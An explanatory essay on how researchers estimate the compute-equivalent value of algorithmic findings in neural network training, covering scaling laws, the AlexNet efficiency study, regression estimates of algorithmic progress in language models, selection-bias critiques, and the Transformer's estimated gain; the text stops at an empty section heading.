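# Estimating the effective-compute value of individual findings about training neural networks

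## What a compute-equivalent gain measures

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until it performs well on a large set of examples. Researchers keep finding ways to improve this process, such as different network designs, better rules for adjusting the parameters, and cleaner data. One way to value such a finding is to estimate how much extra computation would have produced the same improvement without it. If a new design needs a third of the computation to perform as well as the old one, its compute-equivalent gain is three.

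Compute is a convenient unit for measuring gains because the field's usual scores are hard to compare. Hernandez and Brown (2020) note in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than raising it from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points, and that neither compares directly with a lower error on text. Measuring gains in compute also helps in assessing some proposals for governing AI, which would cap the size of the largest training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) points out that steady efficiency gains would weaken any such cap, since developers would learn to do more with the compute below it.

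### Compute, loss and scaling laws

A run's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it performs, each of which is called a FLOP. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) approximates this total for language models as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. For example, training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

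A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is its average prediction error on text, and the error is larger when the model gave less probability to the token that actually followed. No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is never fully predictable. The part that would remain with any amount of compute and data is called the irreducible loss. Better training can reduce only the rest, which is called the reducible loss.

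Reducible loss falls in a fairly regular way as runs grow, and a formula that captures the pattern is a scaling law. Ho and colleagues start from this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. The other constants come from fitting the formula to measured runs. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, the third for having finite data. When a developer splits the compute between model size and data in the best way, the two terms fold into one:

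L = E + k · C^(-a)

*C* is training compute, *k* is a constant, and *a* is the scaling exponent. Plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, reducible loss falls along a straight line whose steepness is *a*.

### The gain as a function of compute

A training recipe is the full set of choices behind a run, including the network's architecture, the optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters), the schedule, the settings, and the model's size relative to its data. Plotting result against compute gives one curve for an old recipe and another for a new one. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the factor by which one must multiply the old recipe's compute to match the new recipe's result, which is the horizontal distance between the curves. The term comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023).

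*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new recipe with compute C/f(C) matches the old recipe with compute C. If f(10^20) = 4, the new recipe needs 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP to match the old recipe at 10^20 FLOP.

Effective compute is the physical compute a developer uses multiplied by the gain over some reference recipe. Hernandez and Brown estimated how much it grew for the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied the roughly 300,000-fold growth in physical compute by the 25-fold growth in their own measure of efficiency, which gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They describe this estimate as more speculative than the rest of their paper, since the 25 comes from image classifiers and the 300,000 from other kinds of systems as well.

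A compute-equivalent gain can be overstated if it leaves out some of the compute involved. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the teacher's training compute. That is a gain of about 30 only if the compute used to train the teacher is not counted. A developer who has never trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP cannot use distillation to get a better model out of 10^25 FLOP than before.

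Whether one number can describe a finding depends on the shape of the loss curves. Suppose the old and new recipes' reducible losses form parallel, downward-sloping straight lines when plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, with the new recipe's line to the left. The gain is then scale-invariant, meaning that the horizontal gap between the lines is the same everywhere. A recipe worth a factor of two at 10^15 FLOP is still worth a factor of two at 10^25, so one small experiment is enough to measure the gain. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, states the same condition for the running costs of AI agents, where the cost of reaching a fixed score summarizes a new generation of agents only if the whole cost curve shifts by a constant factor.

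If the new line falls faster than the old one, the gap between them widens toward the right, and the gain depends on scale. With round exponents of 0.06 for the old recipe and 0.09 for the new, f(C) grows with the cube root of C, so a gain of 2 at 10^15 FLOP becomes 20 at 10^18 and 200 at 10^21. The gain at 10^21 FLOP also depends on which recipe spends that amount. The new recipe needs 200 times less compute to match the old one at 10^21 FLOP, while the old recipe would need about 2,800 times more to match the new one at 10^21 FLOP. Both figures are correct, and they would be equal if the lines were parallel.

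Measured exponents include examples of both cases. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.093 for a modern Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and 0.089 for a Transformer built to a 2017-style recipe, so those two lines are nearly parallel. The exponent for the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time, was 0.067, which gives a visibly flatter line.

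A gain can also shrink with scale, and even reverse. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of several sizes on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, using either the whole sample or what remained after one of five standard quality filters. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results at small compute budgets, but for models of 330 million parameters or more, given enough passes over the text, it beat all five filtered versions. The gain from filtering therefore starts above one and ends below it. This result depends a good deal on the pool of text being fixed, because the strictest filter keeps about 2% of the pool and a large model then trains on the same small set of pages many times. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that not filtering might be the best option from around 10^30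 FLOP, far beyond current training runs.

### Small errors in loss, large errors in compute

Scaling exponents for language models are small, so even large increases in compute reduce the loss only modestly. If the reducible loss is k · C^(-a) with a = 0.09, close to the Transformer fits above, doubling the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(-0.09), which is 0.94. Doubling effective compute therefore reduces it by about 6%. Ten times the compute reduces it by 19%, and halving it takes about 2,200 times the compute.

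Anyone who infers a gain from a difference in loss has to run this calculation backwards:

gain = (old reducible loss / new reducible loss)^(1/a)

With a = 0.09, the power is about 11. Suppose that at equal compute the old recipe reaches a loss of 3.40 and the new one 3.31, and that the irreducible loss is 1.90. The reducible losses are then 1.50 and 1.41, and the gain is 2. An error of 1% in one of the reducible losses, about 0.015, changes the estimated gain by about 12%, since 1.01 to the power 11.1 is 1.12. A finding worth 10% more compute lowers the reducible loss by less than 1%, so a 1% error can hide such a gain completely or produce one that isn't there.

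Errors of 1% are easy to make. An experimenter must choose some settings, called hyperparameters, before training. One is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. If the experimenter tunes it more carefully for the new recipe than for the old one, the old recipe's loss comes out too high, and part of the new recipe's measured gain is due to the tuning. Gundlach and colleagues list this as a key limitation of their own experiments, because better settings that nobody has yet found could shrink the gaps they measured or even change the slopes.

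The exponent is another source of error, and its effect grows with the size of the gain. If a new recipe lowers reducible loss by 30%, an exponent of 0.09 gives a gain of 53. The gain falls to 29 with an exponent of 0.106, the upper end of a range that Gundlach and colleagues cite from comparable experiments, and to 10 with 0.154, which they cite from a study that used different data and a different tokenizer. Because these exponents come from different setups, the spread overstates the uncertainty in any one of them, but it does show how much the estimated gain can change when someone uses an exponent from one study to convert losses from another. The choice of irreducible loss matters less. Published fits on web text range from about 1.7 to 2.0, and when Gundlach and colleagues tested a wider range, the total gain changed much less than it did when they changed the exponent.

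An experimenter can avoid the conversion by training a model with each recipe until both reach the same score, then measuring the compute each one used.

### AlexNet's accuracy for 44 times less compute

Hernandez and Brown did this for image classification, using AlexNet, a network from 2012, as the reference. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet, a benchmark with about 1.28 million training images, and used its score as the target. That score was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, meaning that the correct label was among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of images. They then trained open-source versions of later networks from scratch, mostly with the suggested settings, and recorded how many epochs (full passes over the training images) each one took to reach the target. They calculated the compute by multiplying operations per image, images per epoch, and the number of epochs.

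| Network | Epochs to reach target | Operations per image (billions) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 12 | 7.98 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 3.86 | 2.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes and half the computation per image, so it used 44 times less compute in total. Over seven years, that is a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in computer hardware, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

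The method needs no scaling exponent, but its result is sensitive to when training stops and to the learning-rate schedule. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 epochs and gained the last 0.3 points over the remaining 28. Hernandez and Brown point out that if its training had stopped at epoch 62, the headline efficiency gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The schedule mattered even more. Under the suggested schedule, many of the later networks hit the target at exactly epoch 31, when the learning rate dropped tenfold. Smoothing the schedule for the later networks, but not for AlexNet, often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful effect on final accuracy.

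### Why the threshold changes the answer

VGG-11 and ResNet-50 score poorly in the table, although both ended up well above AlexNet's accuracy, with ResNet-50 finishing near 93%. The comparison is based on reaching 79%, and AlexNet is already about the right size for that, so a network designed for 93% shows little gain.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, objected that the measured gain depends on the chosen accuracy target. An early network can reach an easy target by using somewhat more compute, so later networks seem to save little. It might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, or might never reach it, so better algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress. They estimated how long it took for the required compute to halve, using top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's first guess. The halving time was 7.7 months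 at a target of 60%, 6.7 months at 80%, 5.4 months at 84%, and 0.67 months (about three weeks) at 88%, which was near the best results of the day. Taken literally, the last figure means that efficiency was improving about 250,000-fold a year.

Taken literally, it is misleading. The estimates change only moderately for thresholds up to 84% and then fall sharply, which suggests that the distortion is worst near the limit of what the best models can do. Hernandez and Brown were also concerned about the choice of threshold, so they tried a second one, ResNet-50's accuracy. They found a 10-fold gain in four years, with a doubling every 17 months, almost the same rate as before. A moderate threshold can therefore give a stable estimate, but people usually care most about the frontier.

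Threshold dependence and scale dependence are equivalent, because the old recipe's curve reaches a given accuracy at one particular compute. Choosing a threshold therefore sets the C in f(C). If the curves were parallel, every threshold would give the same gain. If the old curve levels off below the threshold, the gain has no finite value. When the comparison yields only an extremely large number, Hernandez and Brown recommend looking at the whole curve instead.

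### Total gains, component gains and contributions

The factor of 44 measures how much better the whole new recipe is than the whole old one. Most large published figures also compare whole recipes, including the roughly 22,000-fold gain for language models that Gundlach and colleagues take from Ho and colleagues.

To estimate how much of the total gain belongs to one component, researchers usually run an ablation, in which they remove or revert the component, train again, and measure what is lost. In one of their ablations, Hernandez and Brown removed batch normalization, a technique that keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, from a ShuffleNet and could not get the network to learn at all. Taken at face value, this result makes the technique infinitely valuable, but they suspected that the network would have learned with more carefully chosen starting parameters. If so,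 the ablation mostly measured how much the rest of the recipe had come to rely on batch normalization.

Because components interact, the value of each depends on the order in which they are added. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, averages a component's contribution over every order. Suppose an old network scores 60%. A better algorithm alone raises the score to 70%, more compute alone raises it to 64%, and the two together raise it to 80%. The algorithm adds 10 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, while compute adds 4 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second. The averages are 13 points for the algorithm and 7 for compute, which add up to the full 20. This split of 65% to 35% is close to a real estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 64.9% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 to algorithms and 35.1% to compute. They needed a fitted statistical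 model because the calculation requires the accuracy of combinations that nobody had built.

The same rule can divide a gain between two findings, but it averages the logarithms of the compute factors because the factors multiply. Suppose finding A alone is worth a factor of 2, finding B alone a factor of 3, and both together only a factor of 4, rather than the 6 that multiplying the separate gains would give. The Shapley shares are then about 1.6 for A and 2.4 for B, and their product is 4 up to rounding.

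Even if the gain is divided fairly, a finding's share does not measure its counterfactual contribution, meaning the difference it made to the world. That depends on facts that training runs can't measure, such as when someone else would have published the same finding. Suppose one group publishes a component worth a factor of 1.5, and another group would have published it a year later. The first group then gave the field that factor for one year, plus whatever others built on it in the meantime. An ablation would give 1.5 regardless of when, or whether, the second group would have published.

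## Estimating the total from 231 language models

Retraining old networks, as Hernandez and Brown did for image classifiers, gives a clean comparison, but only between the few systems that can be rebuilt. Ho and colleagues instead collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted one formula to them, in which a model's loss depends on its size, training data and publication date. They counted any improvement in later models that size and data did not explain as algorithmic progress. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, and most later discussion of the subject starts from this estimate.

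Erdil and Besiroglu introduced the method in 2022 for image classifiers. They fitted a formula to many networks at once, so they didn't have to choose an accuracy target. They estimated a halving time of nine months, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites their 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

### The data and the formula

Ho and colleagues started from more than 400 models, most of them from about 200 papers, plus 25 that they evaluated themselves. Each had a score on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank, three collections of text that researchers have long used for testing. The score was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Only 231 models also had the publication date, parameter count and training set size that the formula needs. The main analysis used at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 more. It covered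 only pretraining, the main phase of training on a large body of text, and excluded distilled models.

The formula starts from the scaling law in the previous section, with its separate penalties for finite model size N and finite data D. Ho and colleagues replaced both quantities with "effective" versions that grow exponentially with the calendar year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀. A billion tokens in 2020 then do the work of some larger number of tokens in 2015. Written out, this gives

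L = (A/N^α) · e^(−α_year·(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−β_year·(Y − Y₀))

The exponents α and β describe how loss falls as model size N or the amount of data D increases. The coefficients α_year and β_year describe how loss falls with later publication dates when N and D stay the same. This version omits the irreducible loss E because the data were insufficient to estimate it reliably.

Dividing β_year by β gives the yearly rate of progress. For data, the fitted values were β = 0.040 and β_year = 0.036, so effective data grew at a rate of 0.036/0.040 = 0.90 a year, and one token was equivalent to e^0.90, or about 2.5, tokens a year earlier. For model size, the values were 0.068 and 0.004, which give a rate of 0.06 a year. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add up to 0.96. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 2.6 each year and halves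 every 8.7 months. The published halving time of 8.4 months is the median over many random resamplings of the dataset of models, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It corresponds to a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3.

The split between data and model size is much less reliable than the total. Neither yearly coefficient is statistically significant on its own, and when resampling pushes one up, the other tends to go down. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, wrote in a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to model size, while the total stayed fairly stable.

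### Choosing among 90 versions

The data do not require this particular formula, so Ho and colleagues tried about 90 specifications, combining 15 structures with different strengths of regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme coefficients. Some structures gave each test text its own constants or its own exponents. Some let only model size or only data improve with time, and some let the scaling exponents change from year to year.

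To choose among the specifications, they fitted each to all the models but one, predicted the missing model's loss, and repeated this for every model. Their preferred version has separate constants A and B for each test text but shares everything else, and it explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. The versions with changing exponents did about as well, typically explaining between 88% and 91%.

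Because of that near-tie, the data from the 231 models don't show whether new recipes shifted the loss curve sideways or made it steeper. A steeper curve, which means a changed exponent, would make the gain depend on scale. Ho and colleagues' preferred formula assumes a sideways shift, so it gives one rate for all scales.

The halving time changed little under most of the alternatives they tried. It was 8.8 months with an irreducible loss in the formula, 8.0 months with an adjustment for vocabulary size, and 8.1 months when they modeled the correlation between results from the same paper. It changed most when they redefined the data to count every token seen in training, including repeats, and dropped models with an unknown number of passes. The halving time then fell to 3.5 months, with an interval of 1.4 to 20.9.

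### Twenty-two thousand times less compute

The trend implies that, from 2014 to 2023, better pretraining methods improved performance as much as using 22,000 times more compute would have. Ho and colleagues date this gain from 2014, the year of the earliest model whose training compute they knew, but later authors often date it from 2012, when the dataset begins.

A nine-year total is extremely sensitive to the halving time. A halving time of 8.4 months gives about 7,400, and one of 7.5 months gives about 22,000. At the ends of the 95% interval, 14.3 months gives about 190 and 4.5 months gives about 17 million. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and point out that no comparison in their dataset shows a gain of even 10,000. They also warn that some findings probably stop helping at larger scales, and others do little at small ones, so the total doesn't mean that someone could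 now train a tiny model to match a huge one from a few years ago.

Over the same period, physical compute grew about a million-fold, by their estimate. Effective compute therefore grew about 22-billion-fold, and physical compute accounts for 58% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

For particular pairs of models, they also used Shapley values to divide up the improvement from one model to the other. This calculation splits the fall in predicted perplexity rather than the growth in effective compute, so the shares need not match the 58%.

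| Older and newer model | Larger models and more data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

Across all the pairs Ho and colleagues considered, scaling accounts for roughly 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%. The algorithmic share is smaller for later pairs. They doubt that this reflects a slowdown in research, because their fits show no fall in the rate of algorithmic progress after the Transformer appeared. More likely, developers started spending much more on compute.

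The date term also captures more than algorithms, since it includes anything that lowered measured perplexity over the years. One example is better training data, which the method can't separate from better use of data. Another is longer contexts, which let models see more preceding text when they predict a token. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly effect of longer contexts is 10–60% of the effect they ascribe to algorithms.

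The choice of training text can matter even more. In one experiment they cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training mix of a 1.3-billion-parameter model cut its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. Perplexity falls by about 10% in an average year in their data, so this change equals nearly four years of progress. They expect this change to have affected only a small number of the models.

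### A wider interval in the published version

The estimates changed when the paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024. Ho and colleagues now reported 6.1 months for their preferred formula (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3) and 7.5 months for all specifications pooled (1.7 to 22.5). In the abstract, they give about 8 months, with a 90% interval of around 2 to 22.

A period of 22 months corresponds to a factor of 1.5 per year, and 2 months to a factor of 64 per year. Ho gave this range for the paper in Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter and attributed the widening to updated data. The range is also wider partly because it is pooled and includes the disagreement between formulas, while the narrow range of 4.5 to 14.3 months assumes the preferred formula. The first version of the paper already had a pooled range of 1.5 to 17.6 months, from its ten best specifications.

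### When better developers choose different amounts of compute

The formula behind all of these intervals assumes that algorithmic quality depends only on the date, as if every developer in 2022 had equally good methods. More data of the same kind would not fix this. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that the assumption is false and that it does more than add noise. Developers know roughly how good their algorithms are, for instance from small experiments, before they decide how much to spend on a large run. If that knowledge affects the decision, the fit will confuse the effect of scale with the effect of quality.

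Whitfill works this out for data alone, by assuming a very large model and no irreducible loss. Let ε stand for how much better or worse a developer's methods are than the trend for that year. The true relationship is then

ln L = ln B − β·ln D − β_year·(Y − Y₀) − β·ε

A researcher who can't observe ε fits the same equation without its last term. With a large sample, the error in the estimated rate of progress, β_year/β, comes to

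error = −(β_year/β + g) · c/(v + c)

Here g is the yearly growth in the logarithm of dataset size, v is the variance of that logarithm around its trend, and c is its covariance with ε. As long as v + c is not negative, the error has the opposite sign to c.

A positive c means that the developers with the best methods also use the most data. The fit then attributes gains from good methods to data and too little improvement to the date, so it underestimates progress. This could happen if developers who are good at building datasets are also good at designing algorithms.

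A negative c means that developers with weaker methods compensate by using more data. Large datasets then look less useful than they are, and the estimate of progress is too high. Whitfill's example is a company that can already release the leading model using a modest amount of data, and so has no reason to collect more.

To see how large the error might be, Whitfill ran a simulation with the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The fit returned 16.5% a year when the correlation between dataset size and quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The 93% is close to the 0.90 that Ho and colleagues found for data, so a moderate negative correlation could have made their estimate about twice the true rate. Whitfill cautions that the exact size of the error depends on how much quality is assumed to vary between developers.

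### The factor of nine

Some evidence suggests that the original fit overestimates progress in the data part of the estimate. Selection can't bias the exponent for data in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, and two such studies found an exponent of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The rate of progress is β_year divided by β, so using 0.37 instead of 0.04 would make the rate about nine times smaller. The data part would then show an improvement of about 10% a year instead of a factor of 2.5.

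Whitfill stresses that this is a first-pass argument, because the exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the discrepancy and attributed it to the range of their data. About 80% of their models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and over much of that range the competing scaling laws have similar slopes.

Irreducible loss is another likely reason. The experimental exponent describes how the reducible loss falls, while a formula with E = 0 is fitted to the total loss, which falls proportionally more slowly. Ho and colleagues discount this explanation because their exponents barely changed when they added an irreducible term. But the fitted term for WikiText-103 was zero, so the test subtracted nothing from the loss on that dataset.

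Whitfill's equations also show that selection can't explain the whole gap. In them, the true β_year equals the fitted β_year minus g times the error in β. With the numbers above, that is 0.036 − 0.33g, which is negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year. Training sets grew far faster than that between 2012 and 2023, so a true exponent of 0.37 would mean that algorithms had been getting worse.

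A much smaller error would still change the estimate substantially. If datasets doubled every year and the true exponent were 0.06 instead of 0.04, the yearly gain from data efficiency would fall from a factor of 2.5 to about 1.4 under the same equations. The factor of nine is probably too large, but the objection behind it is still valid. Ho acknowledged this in 2026, calling the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter.

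### Differences between developers in the same year

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how unequal developers are in practice. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They explained each model's score by its training compute, release period and developer, and attributed the remainder to the individual model. They then converted each effect into the multiple of compute that would have changed the score by the same amount.

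Progress shared by all developers made models 7.5 times more compute-efficient between the first period (late 2022 to autumn 2023) and the last (mid-2024 to early 2025). The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so efficiency grew by a factor of roughly 3.5 per year. Differences between developers could be larger. Compared with small developers' models, Microsoft's used compute about 60 times more efficiently and DeepSeek's 2.3 times more efficiently. Even after removing the effects of developer and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times more efficient than those at the 10th.

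Some of that spread comes from things other than better algorithms. A developer may have used a larger teacher model whose compute isn't counted, or tuned its model for the kind of question on the test. The compute figures for several large proprietary models are also highly uncertain outside estimates. Still, differences of this size make it hard to defend a formula in which quality depends only on the date.

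Mertens and colleagues also provide weak evidence about the direction of Whitfill's error. In their data, developers that train larger models tend to be less efficient, a pattern that makes progress look too fast, but the relationship is imprecise and not statistically significant.

The estimate from their regressions also depends heavily on which models are included. For the larger models of ten major developers, the same conversion gives about 51 for shared progress instead of 7.5. For those developers' smaller models, it gives about 1.7, from a coefficient that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Each group contains 61 models. Much of the difference arises because the estimated benefit of compute is less than half as large for the larger models, so a given improvement in score converts to much more compute.

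Mertens and colleagues also attribute most of the performance at the frontier to compute. They put its share at 80–90% for the best models, after a period in which the compute used for the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold. Efficiency matters more for matching performance that others have already reached. The compute needed for a fixed, low score fell 50-fold among the major developers, and about 8,000-fold when the researchers included small developers.

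### Later estimates, from 3 to 60 times a year

Researchers have since tried to update the rate for models that people actually use, which they judge by benchmarks instead of perplexity. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to put scores from different tests on one scale. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a capability C for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so that a model scores 50% when the two are equal. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

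C = k·ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data.

The paper estimates k only within families of models that share a training recipe, so differences in compute are not mixed up with differences in methods. This partly answers Whitfill. Only three families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year.

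Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small differences in k greatly change the estimated yearly rate. The first two Llama families gave k values of 0.18 and 0.20, and yearly rates of 5 and 4. Llama 3.1, the third, gave a k of 0.12 and a rate of 20. Across the three, the intervals run from 1 to 50. The method also assumes that k never changes, which again rules out gains that grow with scale.

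*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, uses a simpler method. For each of several levels on a combined benchmark score, Scher found the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and an average with subjective weights was about 60-fold. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

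These rates are higher partly because they include post-training and measure how quickly developers catch up with a level that someone has already reached, which is easier when stronger models can generate training data. The lines are also very noisy. Ho notes in the Epoch AI newsletter that one of them implies a 30,000-fold fall per year. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued every month for a year, the total would be a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

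*The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks what it costs to use a model to reach a given benchmark score. It limits the comparison to open models, to reduce the effect of competition, and divides out the fall in hardware prices, which leaves an efficiency gain of a factor of about 3 per year. This gain is in running models rather than training them, so it supports the training estimates only loosely.

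Ho's own best guess in February 2026 was a factor of 10 per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, counting all training compute, including post-training.

| Source | Period or basis | Method | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, first version | 2012–2023, perplexity | Formula with calendar year | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) |
| Ho and colleagues, NeurIPS version | 2012–2023, perplexity | Many formulas pooled | About 3× (1.5–64×) |
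| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025, MMLU-Pro | Regression with developer effects | About 3.5× |
| Ho and colleagues, *Rosetta Stone* | 38 benchmarks combined | Slope from three Llama families | 6× (1–50×) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025, combined benchmark score | Lines through the most efficient models | 16–60× |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | Published estimates up to 2026 | Judgment | 10× (2–50×) |

Ho thinks the rough agreement between approaches is unlikely to be a coincidence, and therefore defends "several times per year" but declines to give a firm figure. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate that relies on models developers chose to build, so several of these methods could be wrong in the same direction.

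Other work from 2026 mostly uses the same set of numbers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, close to the narrow interval in the first version of Ho and colleagues' paper. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60 times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions the sixfold estimate but uses tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, and after accounting for its figures for hardware and investment, only a factor of about 2.7 is left for algorithms. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still used the original estimate of 8.4 months.

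### A ceiling for all findings together

These totals are mainly useful for valuing a single finding because they set a ceiling. The date term includes every improvement that spread through the field, so the gains from pretraining findings, after removing overlaps, should not multiply to more than the total. At 3 times a year, about a dozen findings worth 10% each would account for the whole year's progress. If researchers reported fifty such findings in a year, most would have to overlap, fail at larger scales or go unused.

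The upper limit is loose, since a 64-fold gain in efficiency each year would allow for more than forty findings. It also includes some gains that don't come from new findings. Ho points out that at 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two don't look that different as algorithms. Ho suspects that much of the gap comes from better data and from older changes that became more valuable as training runs grew.

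This method can't divide the total among individual findings, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, and they recommend experiments for that. Valuing a finding would require a separate term for it in the formula and enough otherwise similar models with and without it. Only a change as big as the Transformer came close to meeting that condition, and its estimated value of about 7 still had an interval of 3 to 46. The effect of a smaller finding would be far smaller than the noise. In their fit, loss falls roughly as the twentieth root of compute, so at a loss of 3, a finding worth 10% more compute would lower perplexity by about 1.4%. By comparison, undoing the way WikiText-103 splits up its words, which only changes how the test text is prepared, has improved perplexity by about 10%.

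## The Transformer: one change valued from 7 to 352 times

Among findings about language models, the Transformer is the best candidate for an individual effective-compute estimate. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017, and nearly every leading language model since then has used it. Several groups have estimated its compute-equivalent gain, with results ranging from 7 to 352 times. Much of this spread comes from the groups' use of different baselines and scales.

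Before 2017, most neural language models were recurrent networks, and the most successful kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory, so a passage of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 consecutive steps. A Transformer instead uses self-attention, which compares each token directly with all the earlier ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) explains that this lets it process all the tokens at once during training, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length. The parallel processing keeps chips busy and shortens training, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations. A compute-equivalent gain counts only operations, so the figures below don't include this speedup.

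### How a 4.6% lower loss becomes a factor of seven

Ho and colleagues valued the Transformer by adding one term to the formula they had fitted to published language models. The term multiplies the predicted loss of Transformers, and only Transformers, by a constant. The data included 103 Transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. They found that a Transformer's loss was typically 4.6% lower (95% interval 3.0% to 7.0%) than that of a non-Transformer with the same size, data and date.

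This small difference in loss becomes a large factor because compute has so little effect on loss in their fit. The main version of the formula has an exponent of 0.068 for model size and 0.040 for data. If a developer splits compute between the two in the best way, the exponent for compute is

0.068 × 0.040 / (0.068 + 0.040) = 0.025

Doubling the compute then lowers the loss by 1.7%. Lowering it by 4.6% takes 2.7 doublings, or 6.5 times the compute. The version of the formula that includes the Transformer term has slightly different exponents, 0.079 and 0.029, which would give a factor of about 9. The published estimate of 7.2 is the median from 100 resamplings of the data, and its 95% interval is 3.3 to 45.7.

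The estimated gain depends as much on the exponent as on the measured difference in loss. With the exponent fixed at 0.025, losses 3.0% to 7.0% lower would mean gains of about 3 to 18 times, so the upper part of the published interval probably reflects uncertainty about the exponents. With the rounded exponent of 0.05 that Ho and colleagues also give, the same 4.6% reduction in loss would mean a gain of only 2.6 times.

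This method can't show whether the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, because the formula gives all architectures the same exponents. The estimate is 7.2 for a run of 10^25 FLOP and 6.6 for one of 10^22. Ho and colleagues give two reasons why the estimate might be too low. Transformers may have a bigger advantage on long passages, which the analysis doesn't control for. The architecture may also have made it easier to use large amounts of compute well, in which case the progress that the formula attributes to compute is partly due to the Transformer.

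### Values from translation systems

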